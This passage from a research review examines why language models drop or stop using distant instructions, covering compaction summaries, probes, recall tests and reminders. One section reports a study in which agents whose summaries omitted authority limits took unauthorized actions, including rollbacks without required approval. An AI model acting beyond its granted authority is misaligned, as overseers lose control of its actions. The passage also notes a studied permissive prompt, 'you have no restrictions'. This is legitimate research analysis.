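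They count only the wrong facts as a real loss of information and treat the rest as problems of formatting or generation. That seems too generous for "unanswerable", which a careful model should write when the answer is no longer in its input. The other failures can mislead anyone who measures compliance, because a model that writes nothing breaks most format rules even if it has lost none of them.

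In their tests on conversations, accuracy depended heavily on which text the software compressed. The main version left the user's messages intact and merged only the assistant's replies, eight tokens at a time. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 47.6 percent of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 49.0 percent from the full text. When the researchers compressed the user's messages instead, accuracy fell to 8.7 percent, even though the conversation as a whole shrank by only about a tenth. Accuracy was higher, at 21.7 percent, when they deleted the assistant's replies altogether.

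A compressor that leaves the user's words intact would keep the euro rule however far back it was, because the user typed it, but it could lose a rule that the agent read in a file.

### Summaries in agent sessions

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how many project constraints survive compaction, in which a summary replaces the conversation. They scattered 20 constraints through an 88-turn conversation of 23,000 characters, stating each once in passing. One constraint set the retry limit at 7 attempts instead of the usual 3. They then had the conversation summarized, continued the work, summarized the summary, and so on.

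| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Constraints preserved | Share of the previous round's constraints that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

With the full conversation in context, the model kept all 20 constraints. These figures are averages over five runs. Part of the later loss may come from lack of space. If the ratios refer to the original 23,000 characters, the third summary had about 740 characters, or at most about 37 per constraint. The first had about 2,600, more than enough for every constraint, so the damage there probably came from how content was selected.

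Zahn and Chana also compressed 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, and report that Claude could then answer 40 percent of 20 questions about them. That figure is hard to believe, because it implies that about 800 facts were kept in fewer than four characters each, and a single measured value such as 47.3 takes four. In the paper's comparison of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the questions at 5-fold compression or above, which is much more plausible.

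The comparison also weakens their conclusion that the loss is architectural. At 2-fold compression, Claude Opus still answered 80 percent of the questions, Sonnet 4.5 answered 25 percent and GPT-5.4 none. Summaries of equal length can evidently differ a great deal in what they keep. (Zahn and Chana propose a rival to summaries, a database of separately stored facts, so they had a reason to look for large losses.)

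Length alone reduced accuracy far less. When the facts were still in its context, Sonnet 4.5 answered 99 to 100 percent of such questions correctly, even with 7,000 facts filling 97.5 percent of its window.

When a summary had dropped a fact, Claude replied that it didn't have the information. Xu and colleagues saw much the same with Qwen2.5-7B. Working from summaries, it answered only 18.4 percent of all questions correctly, but it recognized 97 percent of the unanswerable ones. The user gets no such warning about a lost constraint, because no question reveals the gap. According to Zahn and Chana, the model goes back to ordinary defaults, such as 3 retries, and keeps working.

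Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied the consequences of such a loss. They gave five models legitimate jobs in a simulated workplace, such as restoring a faulty service, and limited what each agent could do without approval. They counted a loss of control only when an agent took an unauthorized action that had an effect. The first experiment covered six kinds of work and varied whether the agent could see the limits and whether it could take an unauthorized action. The agent always had an authorized way to proceed.

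| | No unauthorized action available | Unauthorized action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits omitted from the summary | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column are inevitable because an agent can't take an action that isn't available. The second column shows the effect. In ten other kinds of work, agents lost control in 62 percent of runs without the limits and in none of the runs with them.

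To test whether compaction itself was harmful, Ying and colleagues gave agents the full text, a summary that kept the limits on what they could do, or a summary that omitted those limits. They ran each version 100 times across four kinds of work. Agents never broke the limits with the full text or the first summary, but did so in 87 percent of runs with the second. In one job, the second summary included the agent's permission to roll back the faulty service but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval, and agents went ahead with the rollback in all 25 runs.

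The 87 percent comes from the four kinds of work with the highest failure rates among the ten, so 62 percent is a better guide to the general effect. Neither number measures how often real summaries omit such limits, because the researchers deliberately removed them. Ying and colleagues argue that summaries naturally report progress and leave out prohibitions, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it. Zahn and Chana's figures are closer to a rate of omission, but they cover technical decisions rather than limits on authority.

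An agent that no longer has a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Without the limits, Tencent's hy4-preview lost control in 30 percent of runs across the ten kinds of work, and MiniMax-M2.7 in 92 percent. Neither model had the rule, so the difference must come from how cautiously each behaves by default.

Token distance affects whether a rule survives summarization only indirectly, through the number of times the rule has been summarized. Two rules that arrived since the last compaction go through the same summary, even if one is 50,000 tokens back and the other 1,000. A rule from before that compaction has been through more rounds, and each round can drop it. If each round kept a rule with 90 percent probability, about 73 percent of rules would survive three rounds and 35 percent would survive ten.

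A summary that keeps a distant rule also brings it closer to the text that follows, so compaction could improve compliance with that rule. The experiment by Ying and colleagues couldn't detect such an improvement, because agents with the full text already kept to their limits in every run.

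## Whether a distant instruction is lost or present but unused

Once compaction has deleted a rule, a model can follow it only by luck. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026), an article on the trade site VentureBeat, describes rules as lost in this way in long agent sessions generally. In its example, an agent spends days checking company data, and by the third day the rules in its system prompt have left its "active memory". That could well happen if the agent's software trims or summarizes the session. But an ordinary transformer with the whole session in its window still has the rule's keys and values in its cache. For such a model, the strong form of the hypothesis must mean that no information about the rule reaches the states from which the model predicts its next token, and researchers can test this by looking for that information in those states.

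### Reading a model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states while leaving the model itself unchanged. Suppose they want to know whether a state *h* reveals which of several rules opened a session. They run the model on many sessions, label each state with the rule that was in force, and fit weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ for each rule *c* so that

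$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}\cdot h+b_{c'})}$$

is high for the right rule. If the probe then picks the right rule in new sessions, the state contains information about it. Such a probe is linear, because each rule's score is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, used linear probes on two tasks from Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle*, with prompts of 100 identifier pairs or 30 passages. A probe at every layer was trained to predict the position of the correct pair or passage in the prompt from the last token's state.

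Lu and colleagues found a pattern they called "know but don't tell" in Llama 3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma. With the identifiers, at least one layer always had a probe that found the location almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that there was none. With the passages, the best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, wherever the right passage was.

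The comparison favors the probe, because choosing among 100 places takes less than 7 bits, while the model has to copy a 128-bit identifier without a mistake. The failures are still puzzling, since a model that has located the right pair should be able to attend to it and copy it. But the probe doesn't show that the value itself ever reached the last token, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where information is differs from being able to cite it.

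Their results by layer suggest that a model may also fail because it locates the right passage too late. When that passage was in the middle of the prompt, the probes could locate it only at deeper layers, and their accuracy dropped again after that. The deeper the layer at which its location became readable, the less often the model answered correctly. Late discovery may leave too few layers to retrieve the content and use it. A distant rule could fail in the same way if the model finds it too late in computing a token to affect which token it chooses. However, a difficult position might both delay the discovery and lower accuracy for some other reason.

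### Probes for instructions

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) probed for instructions instead of facts. They tested 17 models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 20 short system prompts and 100 general questions. Linear probes showed that the models encode the category of the system prompt at every layer.

Usama and Chang also measured how much each prompt changed the model's computation. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activations in a layer with and without the prompt. It is 1 when the two sets of activations have the same structure and 0 when they are unrelated. They counted a layer as changed if its score was below 0.95. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

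| Category | What the system prompt does | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Assigns a character or profession | 50.3% |
| Format | Specifies the structure of the output | 44.5% |
| Domain | Restricts the subject | 26.2% |
| Safety | Tells the model what to refuse or moderate | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Says almost nothing | 4.9% |

Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a safety prompt but don't deeply act on it, and that this explains why users can easily get around such prompts. That conclusion goes further than the data. The questions covered areas such as factual recall, reasoning and creative writing, where a rule about refusing dangerous requests doesn't apply, so even a model that obeyed the rule perfectly would show almost no change in its computation. A persona such as a Shakespearean actor, by contrast, affects every sentence. The euro rule is like the safety prompts because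 it applies only when a price comes up.

CKA can also miss a small but decisive change. If *X* is the matrix of activations without the prompt and *E* is the change that the prompt makes, Usama and Chang prove that, for small changes,

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\;\lesssim\;\frac{2\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F},$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of a matrix. If the activations vary mostly along one direction, a change a tenth as large as the activations lowers CKA by only about 0.02 at most, too little for the layer to count as changed. Yet Usama and Chang themselves cite work in which a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses.

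They also report that restrictive prompts and permissive ones, such as "you have no restrictions", have nearly the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. But the profile measures only how much each layer changes, so two opposite instructions could have the same profile while pushing the layers in opposite directions.

Their patching experiment is better evidence that models use what they encode, because it tests whether a state affects the output, which a probe can't do. The researchers ran each model with a system prompt on ten coding requests, but replaced the activations in some layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five most changed layers altered the share of code in the output more than replacing the five least changed ones.

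These experiments all covered short distances, though. The safety prompts averaged 15 tokens and came before a single question. Researchers could use the same probes and patches to study a rule 100,000 tokens back, ideally applying them at the token right before a price, where the model needs the rule.

### What a probe can miss

*What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that probes in general can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, according to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), because the state may lack the information or a linear classifier may be unable to read it.

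A probe may also succeed because of its own ability to fit patterns. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) therefore measures how much better the same family of linear probes performs on a model's state than on a blank input of zeros.

Another problem is that a probe may rely on surface clues. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used hidden states to detect mistakes, and scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random mistake above a random correct answer. In one task, the right label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. Predicting mistakes from the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so a probe could do well without detecting any deeper judgment by the model. Adding hidden states to the information from the output raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. The gains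 were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 and 0.060.

A model's hidden states sometimes hold much more information than its written answer shows. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answer did, especially for less common statistics. But the language model had learned those facts in training, so the result is weak evidence about whether hidden states retain a rule given in the prompt.

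A probe for the euro rule could succeed by detecting euro amounts the model has already written. The text after the rule must therefore be the same in every session, as in Xiang's measurements of the prompt offset. Xiang also found that a linear classifier could detect a one-character change to the prompt from the hidden state 512 tokens later when Qwen 2.5-0.5B was untrained, but not after it was trained.

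This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the strong form in an ordinary transformer, but it falls well short. A single character carries far less information than a 50-token rule, and nothing in the shared text gave the model a reason to look that character up. Part of the trace also becomes harder to read before it disappears. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m, the part of the offset common to all the passages faded with an exponent of 0.58 to 0.67, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the offset's overall size. With exponents of 0.65 and 0.55, for example, a 64-fold increase in distance leaves 7 percent of the common part but 10 percent of the overall size. The difference comes from traces that point in different directions after different passages, which a single linear probe can't pick up reliably.

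### Asking for the rule

Asking the model to recall the instruction is simpler than probing it, and the model uses the cache as well as its current state to answer. In a late-2026 test by OpenRouter, a company that connects developers to many models, five models recalled without error a rule that appeared 4 percent of the way into sessions of up to 3.2 million characters. At four characters per token, the rule in the longest sessions was nearly 770,000 tokens back, more than seven times the distance between the euro rule and the second price.

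The test had few trials, and after *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 10 percent for 30 trials. But the result agrees with larger tests of fact recall, such as Zahn and Chana's, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never missed a fact even with its window nearly full. So current models don't seem to lose an early rule as long as its text is still in the window.

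The same five models failed to count events spread over the session. Counting requires every event at once, so it can fail even if the model could find each event separately. If a model has a 99 percent chance of detecting each of 200 events, it detects all of them only 13 percent of the time. A model would have this problem with a rule such as "add a progress report after every tenth file", even though it could reproduce the rule perfectly.

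Recalling a rule on request is still easier than obeying it unasked. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) argued more broadly that long-context tests often show steady performance at every length but are too narrow to represent how people use long inputs.

Checking a draft for compliance is also harder than finding a rule, because many violations are omissions. AbsenceBench, a test described by Willison (2025), gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, and the model has to identify the missing parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, scored 95.4 on number sequences but only 30.9 on proposed changes to software. A price without its original currency in brackets is this kind of error, because the draft contains no wrong token to detect.

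A model may recall an instruction correctly even when its memory of it is partly degraded. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, using small adapters with limited capacity. As the number of facts grew, the models began to fail on reworded questions earlier than on direct ones. The parallel is loose because these facts were in trained weights instead of a prompt. Still, the result suggests that a memory can be strong enough to answer a direct question but too weak to answer a less direct one, so an instruction could be partly lost instead of either lost or present.

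### When the signal is never far away

If distance itself weakens an instruction, supplying the instruction again at every token should prevent the decline. *DIAL* (2026) comes close to testing this. It trains a method that steers a model toward a concept by changing the model's hidden state at every token it writes. The test combined ten requests from AxBench, an established set of steering tasks, into one conversation and kept each earlier reply in the context.

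When the model learned of the concept only from the first prompt, its score for expressing the concept fell to 0.64 out of 2 in later turns. Steering held up better, but over turns 2 to 10 the steered model still scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked one at a time. Distance from the instruction can't explain that drop, because the steering acted at every token.

The accumulated replies may have competed with the steering, or the method may have worked worse in conversations because it was trained only on single replies. The second explanation has some support, since adding earlier turns to half of the training examples reduced the drift. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis, although the training improved resistance to a long conversation rather than retrieval of a distant instruction.

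A fine-tuned variant, DIAL-LoRA, reads the concept from a line of text before its response. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the variant lost the concept from the second turn on, even after the same long-context training, and its overall score was 0.12 by turn 10. Presumably the line was always close to the response in training, so the variant never learned to use it from further back. If so, long training texts help only when the examples require the model to use distant text.

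### Competition from similar text

Later text can push a rule further away and also give the model something else to follow. *Unable to Forget* (2025) isolated this interference by listing a series of updates to the same set of keys, then asking only for the latest values. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and models gave values that later updates had replaced. The correct values were near the end of the prompt, just before the question, so a long distance could not explain the errors.

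In that experiment, old items interfered with new ones. The same tendency would favor a euro rule at the top of a session over a dollar rule further down, but it would cause problems for a user who starts with dollars and then switches to euros. This weakness is more a failure to identify which of several similar items is current than a loss of information.

Wang and colleagues offer a theory of how crowding could cause real loss. Suppose a memory of *B* bits has to hold *M* unrelated facts, each with *K* equally likely answers. To keep the share of wrong answers down to *D*, the memory needs at least

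$$R_K(D)=\log_2K-h_2(D)-D\log_2(K-1)$$

bits per fact, where $h_2(D)=-D\log_2D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. Storing a fact with ten possible answers perfectly takes 3.32 bits. By this formula, a 320-bit memory could hold 100 such facts with an error rate of 1.1 percent, but with 1,000 facts the error would be at least 65.3 percent, not far from the 90 percent expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues also put growing numbers of facts into prompts and asked about those near the middle, using different words from the original text. Errors increased with the number of facts. They call this a qualitative analogue, which is fair, because the theory's main assumption, a fixed *B*, doesn't hold for storage in a transformer's cache, which grows with every fact. The limit might apply to what a model can pass through one token's state, but adding facts also lengthens the input and adds wrong answers to confuse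 with the right one, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

A model with limited memory can still keep the rule. Wang and colleagues show that an ideal learner can store some facts perfectly and ignore others, so additional facts need not damage the ones it keeps. A 50-token rule that governs an entire session would be an obvious one to store, provided training has taught the model to treat it as important.

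### Copying earlier lapses

A model's own replies also compete with the instruction. Willison, in *How to Fix Your Context*, passes on Drew Breunig's description of "context poisoning", in which an error enters the text and the model keeps referring to it. If the model wrongly gives one price in dollars, that price becomes an example for the next.

But copying alone doesn't explain a falling average. Suppose the chance of compliance always equals the share of earlier replies that complied, and the model starts as if it had seen nine compliant replies and one lapse. This is a Pólya urn, a standard model of self-reinforcing chance. Average compliance across sessions stays at 90 percent, because copying successes raises it as much as copying lapses lowers it. Individual sessions diverge, and in the long run about 37 percent of them settle above 95 percent compliance and about 8 percent below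 75 percent.

Copying can lower the average only if models copy lapses more readily than successes. This is plausible for Gamage's ban on bullet points but less so for the euro rule, since a correctly written price is as good an example to copy as a wrong one.

To test whether copying explains the spread between sessions, researchers could make two versions of one session that differ only in whether an early reply breaks the rule, and continue both. If the model then follows the rule less often in the version with the lapse, the early reply caused the difference, since the rule is equally far away in both. If compliance declines equally in both, copying isn't the reason for the decline.

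### Forgetting a rule and setting it aside

Sometimes the model breaks a rule because a later request seems to replace it. If the user asks for a table in dollars for the American office, writing dollars is correct. Breunig describes another pattern, "context clash", in which new material conflicts with something earlier in the prompt, but the term does not specify which the model should follow. The right choice is harder to determine when the user asks the model to match the format of a supplier's invoice and the invoice is in dollars. The model may then set the euro rule aside for this table even though it has not lost the rule, and a program that checks for euro signs will record a failure.

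The recovery in *SEQUOR* after each replacement suggests that models have less trouble when the user explicitly cancels a rule. Cases are harder when the user never says whether the old rule still holds. To identify them, researchers could add a sentence to the original rule saying that it applies to every later request unless the user cancels it by name. If violations then mostly disappear, the model had probably misjudged the rule's scope. The added sentence also makes the rule longer and more prominent, so a control group would need an equally long addition that emphasizes the rule without mentioning scope.

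Asking the model why it wrote dollars is less reliable, because it can invent a reason afterward. The probabilities it gives to the next token are better evidence. Xiang uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the total variation distance. Applied to the euro rule, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_w\left|\,p(w\mid \text{rule},c)-p(w\mid \text{no rule},c)\,\right|,$$

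where *c* is the text after the rule and the sum runs over all possible next tokens *w*. Suppose that, right before a price, the model gives the euro sign a probability of 30 percent with the rule and 2 percent without it, and the dollar sign gets the rest. The distance is 0.28. The model will write dollars in seven sessions out of ten, but the rule clearly reached the output and lost to something stronger.

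A distance of zero would mean that the rule had no effect on that token, but it would not show whether the model had lost the rule or failed to look it up. For a fair comparison, neutral text of the same length has to replace the rule so that all positions stay the same. The text between the rule and the token should contain no prices, because earlier prices would reveal the rule by themselves.

### Which evidence separates loss from poor use

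The same broken rule can therefore have quite different causes, and what researchers observe alongside it determines which ones they can exclude.

| Observation when the model breaks the rule | What it points to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software has removed the rule from the text or the cache | Lost information | Whether later text still gives the rule away |
| The model recites the rule correctly in a copy of the session | Poor use, or a decision to set the rule aside | Whether it could find the rule without being asked |
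| The rule still raises the probability of a compliant token | Competition from something stronger | Whether that is habit, copying or a later request |
| A clearer statement of scope restores compliance | A misjudged scope | How much the added emphasis helped |
| A linear probe can't find the rule in the current state | No firm conclusion | Whether the cache or a nonlinear probe would reveal it |
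| Compliance falls as the session grows | No firm conclusion | Nearly everything, including the role of distance |

Kruthof's models belong in the second row because they could recite the constraints they broke. McMillan's coding agents also still had their rule, since they returned to following it after breaking it. The clear cases of loss are deleted cache entries, summaries that omit a rule, and recurrent models that fail to copy long passages.

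*SEQUOR* and Gamage's experiment show that models obey a rule less as a conversation goes on, but neither asked the models to state the rule when they broke it. The results are therefore compatible with the rule being either lost or present but unused. Asking for the rule in a discarded copy of each failed session would have helped distinguish the two.

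## What moving or repeating the instruction achieves

When a model breaks a distant rule, the simplest remedy is to move the rule closer or repeat it. Doing so also tests whether distance caused the failure. If it did, a closer copy should fix the failure as long as only the distance changes, but usually something else changes too.

### The trade-off in placement

Suppose a user pastes in a long contract and asks for a list of its prices in euros. If the instruction comes first, every token of the contract can attend to it, so the model can identify the prices as it processes the text, but the whole contract then separates the instruction from the answer. If the instruction comes last, it is next to the answer, but because of the causal mask, the model computes the contract's keys and values without it. A single copy of the instruction therefore can't have both advantages.

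Putting the instruction at both the start and the end of the prompt combines the advantages of the two positions and adds only the instruction's length in tokens. Repeating the whole prompt has a similar effect, because the model reads the second copy of the contract with the instruction already in its context, but this doubles the input.

Having the request in context while encoding a text can matter more than having it close to the answer. This was the case for two models that searched Tian and colleagues' long table better when the request came before the table than after it.

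A standing rule also doesn't stay at the end of a session. Each new message pushes it further back, so someone has to keep repeating it.

### Placing the instruction after the input

In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made an early case for putting the instruction last. They fine-tuned two copies of each of several small open models to translate and summarize, one on examples with the instruction before the text and the other on examples with the instruction after it.

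LLaMA-7B's score for translating English into Chinese rose from 23.8 to 30.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, when the instruction came last instead of first. The 13-billion-parameter version gained only 0.5. Two linguists checked 1,000 English-to-Chinese samples for invented content and ignored instructions. They found such failures in 4.8 percent of translations with the instruction first and 1.7 percent with it last.

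Putting the instruction last helped most when LLaMA-13B translated German into French, where it raised the score by 9.7 BLEU. The translation examples used in training had paired German only with English, so a model that ignored the instruction would probably write English. With the instruction first, the model scored only 4.9, which suggests that this often happened. But leaving aside French into German, the same model's average on the ten other directions that the training examples didn't cover fell by about 0.3 points when the instruction came last.

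Liu, Zeng and colleagues explain the advantage with Bayes' theorem. For an instruction *i*, an input *x* and a response *r*, they expand the same probability in two ways:

$$p(r\mid x,i)=\frac{p(r)\,p(x\mid r)\,p(i\mid r,x)}{p(x)\,p(i\mid x)}=\frac{p(r)\,p(i\mid r)\,p(x\mid r,i)}{p(i)\,p(x\mid i)} .$$

They associate the middle expression, which contains the probability of the instruction given the input and response, with placing the instruction last, and the right-hand expression with placing it first. But both expressions hold for either order, so the theorem can't explain why order matters. Order must matter because of how a network computes the probability and what it learns from each format.

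Their experiment also can't separate the effect of placement from that of training, because they tested each copy on the format they had trained it on. Most of the translation inputs were short, so the instruction didn't move far. On news articles averaging over 1,000 tokens, placing the instruction last raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

### The request at both ends

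In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues found that putting the request both before and after the text made retrieval from lists of random identifiers nearly perfect but barely helped with Wikipedia passages. With the passages, performance improved slightly when the answer was in the first one and fell slightly when it was elsewhere.

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, likewise found no benefit from repeating the question in reading comprehension. They gave five models 500 questions from each of three datasets. Averaged over models and datasets, accuracy was 73.7 percent with the question after the text and 73.1 percent with the question on both sides. Repeating the question three or five times made no statistically significant difference either. With 500 questions, a score near 70 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the study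 could have missed a small gain in any one test.

The kind of text may explain the different results. In a list of random identifiers, no pair stands out until the question specifies one. An ordinary passage about a person or an event has a subject, so the model can encode the passage usefully before it processes the question. A price in a contract probably falls between these two cases.

### Repeating the whole prompt

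Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent each prompt twice. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks, three of them in two orders, which gave 70 comparisons. When they asked the models not to reason first, repetition improved results by a statistically significant amount in 47 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none.

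Repeating the prompt improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more when the answer options came before the question, as expected with a causal mask. It helped most on tasks the researchers had designed to show its usefulness. In one, a model reads a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't improve performance, so the extra length alone wasn't responsible.

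Repeating the prompt leaves the nearest copy of the question exactly as far from the answer as the only copy was before, so these gains don't come from a shorter distance. They must come from processing the text again with the whole prompt in context, or from having every piece of information twice.

When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, the benefit nearly disappeared. Repetition significantly improved results in 5 of 28 comparisons, significantly worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. The significance threshold was lenient enough that chance alone would produce about three significant differences. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning often starts by restating the request, so the models were already repeating some of it themselves. That restatement may still be thousands of tokens from the final answer, and these mostly short tasks don't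 show whether another copy right before the answer would help.

Repeating only a format rule has had mixed results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) describes a test in which models judged from social media posts whether the writer was depressed. The prompt already included an instruction to answer only yes or no, and the researchers added a second one. The largest improvements, over 10 percent, were all in models based on Mistral's. Most others improved by 1 to 2 percent, while Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. Differences in training seem more likely than distance to explain this pattern.

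### Does drift level off?

Reminders during a conversation come closer to the problem of a standing rule. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested them on models that played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. At each turn, they compared the test model's probabilities for the next token, *q*, with those of GPT-4.1, *p*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

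$$D_t=\sum_w q_t(w)\ln\frac{q_t(w)}{p_t(w)} .$$

The divergence between the two models is zero when they agree completely and grows as they differ. It stayed within a fairly narrow range and didn't rise steadily from turn to turn. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in three models. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal and character rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

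Dongre and colleagues argue that some force pulls drift back toward a stable level. Their evidence is a fit of the equation

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t ,$$

in which they take a negative *b* as a sign of such a force and −*a*/*b* as the stable level. But random variation produces a negative *b* as well. If the divergence varied around a fixed average with no connection between turns, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and *b* would be −1. Four of their six estimates are between −0.95 and −1.25.

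Their estimate for Llama 3.1-8B with reminders is −2.44, which contradicts the idea of a stable level. With that value, any deviation from the supposed equilibrium reverses direction and grows 1.44 times as large at the next turn, so the equation predicts ever wider swings.

The results for reminders are also inconsistent. Dongre and colleagues report that the stable level consistently falls, but their estimate for Llama 3.1-70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. In one place they report that the 8B model's divergence falls from 5.8 to 5.4, and in another that it falls from 0.42 to 0.29.

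Even if divergence from GPT-4.1 stayed constant, compliance might not, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in style without breaking any rule. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, so a plateau there is compatible with the losses that Canaverde and colleagues measured over 50 turns.

### Timing and content of reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of reminders in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

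The researchers tried three kinds of text. The first restated the full description of the student. The second was a generic reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, without describing the persona. For the third, a separate monitor model compared the student's recent ratings with those from the first four messages and wrote an instruction about what to correct.

They sent reminders either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder stayed in the context only for the student's next reply. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the rate of decline after the eighth message, when reminders could begin.

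| Reminder | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Generic | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Generic | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Written by the monitor | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The generic reminder is the best test of whether the models had lost the persona. It had about two-thirds of the effect of restating the full description, even though it contained nothing about ADHD. The models must therefore still have had information about the persona that they weren't using, though some of it could have come from the student's earlier replies instead of the original instruction. For the student with moderate symptoms, the generic reminder's effect wasn't statistically significant.

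The effects were also brief. On the fixed schedule, ratings hardly changed over intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points over intervals without one, though those without one include the steep decline at the start. Replies written under a reminder stayed in the conversation as good examples of the persona, but the decline resumed anyway, so copying earlier replies evidently wasn't enough to maintain the behavior.

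All three kinds of reminder were equally close to the reply, so distance can't explain why the monitor's instructions worked so much better. The reminders differed in content, and the monitor's instructions spelled out how to act on the role. Without that guidance, a model may keep to the role of a distracted student in general but fail to show distraction while answering a question about homework.

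That advantage is probably inflated, because the monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated and so steered the student toward the behavior being scored. The ratings can also fall for reasons unrelated to memory, since a friendly conversation may move on to topics that give the student fewer chances to show symptoms.

Triggered reminders had no clear overall advantage over scheduled ones, and they didn't save effort. With the generic text, the trigger typically fired five times, while the fixed schedule gave three reminders. A triggered reminder also comes only after the model has drifted.

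In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Leins and colleagues describe a related study by Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) that tested restated instructions, summaries and a change to the attention mechanism, among other methods. The largest reported improvement in compliance was 79 percent, but this is the best result across several methods, so it is weak evidence for reminders in particular.

### What else a reminder changes

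A reminder brings the rule closer, but it also adds another copy, draws attention to the rule and indicates that it still applies. Any of these could restore compliance. Mittal's more prominent format for rules had a similar problem, because it changed both the emphasis and the task.

The number of copies alone has a large effect on attention. Suppose software repeats the 50-token euro rule every 2,000 tokens, so that there are 50 copies after 100,000 tokens of other text. Under uniform attention, the copies together get 2.4 percent of the attention, while a single copy would get 0.05 percent. Their share would be the same if all 50 were at the beginning.

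A fair test of distance would compare copies of the instruction spread through a session with the same number of copies at the start. If both arrangements restored compliance equally well, closeness wouldn't be the reason. That result is a serious possibility, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with repeated mathematics problems, a second copy in the middle of the text helped some models almost as much as moving the problem to the end.

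If restating the rule in full improves compliance, that does little to show whether the model had lost the rule, because a restatement would also help a model that had retained the rule but treated it as expired.

If a model breaks a rule placed right before its answer, distance from that rule can't be the cause. The model may be unable to apply the rule, or something else in the text may influence the answer more.

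### Keeping instructions apart from the dialogue

Another approach leaves the instruction at the front and removes text after it. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses simple rules and a small classifier to look for user messages containing an instruction for all later replies. The system puts these messages in a permanent block at the start of every prompt.

The system handles each remaining exchange according to how similar it is to the current question. It restores closely related exchanges in full. For moderately related ones, it keeps the user's words but compresses the model's reply into eight vectors. It leaves the others out of the prompt, although a later question can bring them back.

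Hong, Zhang and colleagues originally blamed the decline on standard attention giving every token equal weight, which it doesn't do. In the revised version, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), they suggest more cautiously that the way software assembles the prompt contributes to it. The table gives Mistral-7B's scores for following a standing instruction, where higher is better.

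| What the prompt contains | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.76 |
| Instruction block and all the model's replies | 6.63 |
| Instruction block and none of the model's replies | 7.89 |
| Instruction block and selected history (the full system) | 8.18 |
| Selected history without the instruction block | 1.95 |
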